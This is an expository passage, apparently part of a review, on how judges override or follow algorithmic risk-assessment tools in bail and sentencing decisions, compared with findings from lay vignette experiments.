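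A judge may override a tool because they disagree with it about who is risky, or only because they prefer to release more or fewer people. To isolate the first reason, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those released miss court or are rearrested. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge has chosen less well than the tool. A judge who is stricter than the tool recommends but jails the people with the highest scores would match the tool exactly.

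Like Kleinberg and colleagues in New York, the researchers used differences in leniency between judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the number of judges at 62, so the group that did better than the tool is only about six people, although the researchers allowed for luck when estimating its size.

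The better and worse judges used the tool's own inputs in much the same way, and they overrode it about equally often. They differed in how they used the other information. The weaker judges:

- were too ready to jail people with an out-of-state address, which says little about risk;
- gave too little weight to aggravating factors;
- set money bail more often, and made worse decisions about the defendants released on it;
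- jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

Angelova and colleagues interpret the last finding as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright points out that it could also come from fear of blame, if such cases draw public attention to lenient judges. Lay experiments would miss the effect either way, because their participants do not hear about violent crimes by released defendants.

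In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges said they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, but the stronger judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These results support the finding from lay experiments that people are poor at recognising a machine's mistakes. They also suggest that more information does not solve this problem for most people, because some of it misleads them. But short vignettes could not have revealed the skill of the best judges, which seems to depend on facts that vignettes omit.

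All the judges in the city had the tool, so the study cannot show whether they would have decided better or worse without it. Judges whose overrides do harm may still decide other cases better with the advice. In Dane County, following the PSA would have produced more false positives than the judge did, but that comparison did not hold the release rate constant, so the two results do not conflict.

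### Aims other than preventing crime

The law allowed judges in that city to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new crime, so their task was fairly close to prediction. Sentencing also has other aims, such as punishment. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied risk assessment in Virginia sentencing, where a tool recommends alternatives to prison for some lower-risk offenders.

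Virginia's judges changed their sentences in response to the tool but often departed from its recommendations. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, they overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of recommendations against it. Stevenson and Doleac found patterns in these departures that suggest judges had other aims. The tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

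Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the offender's age, marital status and employment helped to predict more lenient departures, and that Black offenders received longer sentences. A judge might agree that a young man is likely to reoffend and still think that his age is a reason for mercy. If he reoffends, scoring the lenient sentence as a prediction would count it as a mistake. The longer sentences for Black offenders are harder to explain by a legitimate aim, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that they may reflect bias. An accuracy score would not distinguish mercy from bias, and an experiment that asks only for predictions gives participants no way to show mercy.

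A simulation that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as tentative suggests that if judges had always followed the diversion recommendations, instead of sometimes departing from them, sentences would have been shorter and incarceration lower, but reoffending slightly higher. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score.

The way a tool presents risk can also affect decisions independently of the risk itself. In Kentucky, defendants just inside the "low" range received lenient bail 9.9 percentage points more often than those just inside the "moderate" range, although their scores were nearly the same and the legal recommendation was identical. *Code is law* argues that COMPAS predictions favour jailing over release, so judges who act on them leave a value judgement to the software. Lay experiments could easily test the effect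 of such labels, but only if participants made decisions as well as predictions.

### Using a tool for years

The 2019 experiment took each participant about 25 minutes, but judges may use the same tool for years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the influence of the tool used in Virginia declined over time. Judges could have lost confidence in it or stopped paying attention to it.

If a tool changes 10% of decisions in its first year and that share falls by two percentage points each year, it changes an average of 6% over five years. An experiment that measured only the first hour would overestimate its influence. Wang and Baiocchi instead assume in their calculations that people follow a tool more as they get used to it. Lay experiments cannot show which pattern is more common, because their participants don't have time to become bored with the advice or to see a defendant return to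 court.

### What judges share with laypeople

Judges have legal training and make similar decisions every day, which might protect them from mistakes that laypeople make. For several well-known biases, this does not seem to be the case. Engel cites experiments in which judges:

- anchored their estimates on numbers they had just seen;
- evaluated the same choice differently when researchers described it as a gain or a loss (framing);
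- considered an event more predictable once they knew it had happened (hindsight bias);
- paid too little attention to base rates.

Anchoring and base-rate neglect matter most for machine advice. Lay participants greatly overestimated the risk of arrest for violence when such arrests were rare, and judges may make the same mistake. Judges also have trouble ignoring inadmissible evidence. In one experiment, they were not much better than jurors at disregarding information that could bias them.

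Judges seem better than laypeople at keeping their politics out of legal questions. Engel describes a study by Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues in which laypeople's views on prominent policy issues influenced how they decided cases, while judges' views did not. Another experiment found that legal education reduces the effect of stereotypes, but only when people learn simple rules instead of standards that require judgement. Bail statutes leave much to judgement, so legal training may offer less protection at a bail hearing than in other parts of the law.

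Some differences between judges and laypeople come from court procedures rather than training. In experiments that Engel reviews, people who had to give reasons before deciding were less biased, and the prospect of an appeal made decisions more accurate. Panels made fewer mistakes than individuals, even when researchers only added up the members' votes. But a bail judge usually sits alone, and in Kentucky a few words were enough to explain an override. A lay participant working alone is therefore more like a bail judge than like an appeal court.

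An effect found in the laboratory may not appear in court records. Untrained participants are inconsistent when they turn their view of a case into punitive damages, but a study by Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells did not find the same inconsistency in real awards. A shared bias in vignette experiments therefore suggests similar behaviour in court but does not prove it.

The most direct test would give judges and laypeople the same defendants and the same risk scores. Engel's survey describes no such experiment. Its evidence on machine predictions comes mainly from the 2019 experiment and the one on warnings, both with laypeople. It also includes an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, in which the effect of a risk score varied between defendants. Engel says the effect differed by race, but Albright cites the study as evidence about socioeconomic status, and its title refers to "relatively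 poor defendants".

In a direct test, the result of interest would be:

(judges' accuracy with advice − without advice) − (laypeople's accuracy with advice − without advice)

Recruiting enough judges would be difficult. Suppose researchers found 100 judges and 1,000 laypeople and randomly gave advice to half of each group. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of eight percentage points, the estimated difference between judges' and laypeople's gains from advice would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need to be at least about 4.7 points, which is more than three times the total gain from advice in the 2019 experiment. The experiment could therefore rule out only a large difference between judges and laypeople.

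### The same small effect for different reasons

Advice had a small average effect on accuracy in the 2019 experiment and no detectable effect on errors in Dane County. Judges and laypeople may still use advice differently, because very different behaviour can produce the same average effect.

The first row of this table gives approximate net figures from the 2019 experiment for every 1,000 answers. The two courts are invented.

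| | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 lay participants | 35 | 21 | 14 |
| Court A: judges rarely follow the advice, but know when it is right | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Court B: judges release more people because the recommendation protects them | 57 | 43 | 14 |

Accuracy rises by 1.4 percentage points in every row. The lay participants would benefit from learning to recognise wrong advice. The judges in court A can already do this, and would gain more from following the tool more often. In court B, the most important factor is the cut-off at which the recommendation changes from release to bail. Moving it could change the number of people in jail even if the tool's predictions stayed the same. A lay experiment could correctly predict the average gain in court B and still mislead the court about how to improve that gain.

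An average can also hide differences between judges. If advice raises the accuracy of 10% of judges by five points and lowers that of the rest by half a point, the average effect is close to zero. Engel recommends designing experiments to detect such differences between groups of judges, since most measure only the average effect.

The Dane County estimate is also too imprecise to show that the effects are the same size.

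### Comparing lay findings with evidence from courts

Evidence from a court can support a finding from a lay experiment without confirming the size or cause of the effect. Most of the supporting evidence below comes from a single state or city, and some of it concerns sentencing instead of bail.

| | Lay finding | Evidence from courts |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | People with advice do worse than the tool alone | Angelova and colleagues found this for about 90% of judges at the same release rate |
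| | People are poor at recognising the tool's mistakes | Nearly 70% of the same judges would have done better with random overrides |
| | A wrong score shifts people's judgements | Maryland judges moved towards mistaken sentencing recommendations |
| | People follow advice more when they gain by agreeing | Kentucky judges followed a recommendation that may have reduced blame, though Albright infers this motive |
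| **Contradicted, at least in some courts** | Advice hardly changes the overall share of "yes" and "no" answers | Recommendations clearly increased release without money bail in Kentucky and Utah, though not in Dane County |
| | People given the tool's own facts rarely improve on its advice | About 10% of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city did improve on it, apparently by using other facts |
| **Untested** | General warnings do not make people more accurate | Wisconsin requires warnings, but these court studies did not compare judges with and without them |
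| | Feedback on outcomes reduces overestimates of risk | Judges receive too little feedback for a comparison |
| | Choosing when to show advice improves predictions | Researchers have estimated the effect of such a rule from Dane County data, but the trial did not use one |
| | Advice changes how much weight people give to risk | Court records contain rulings, but not judges' own estimates of risk |
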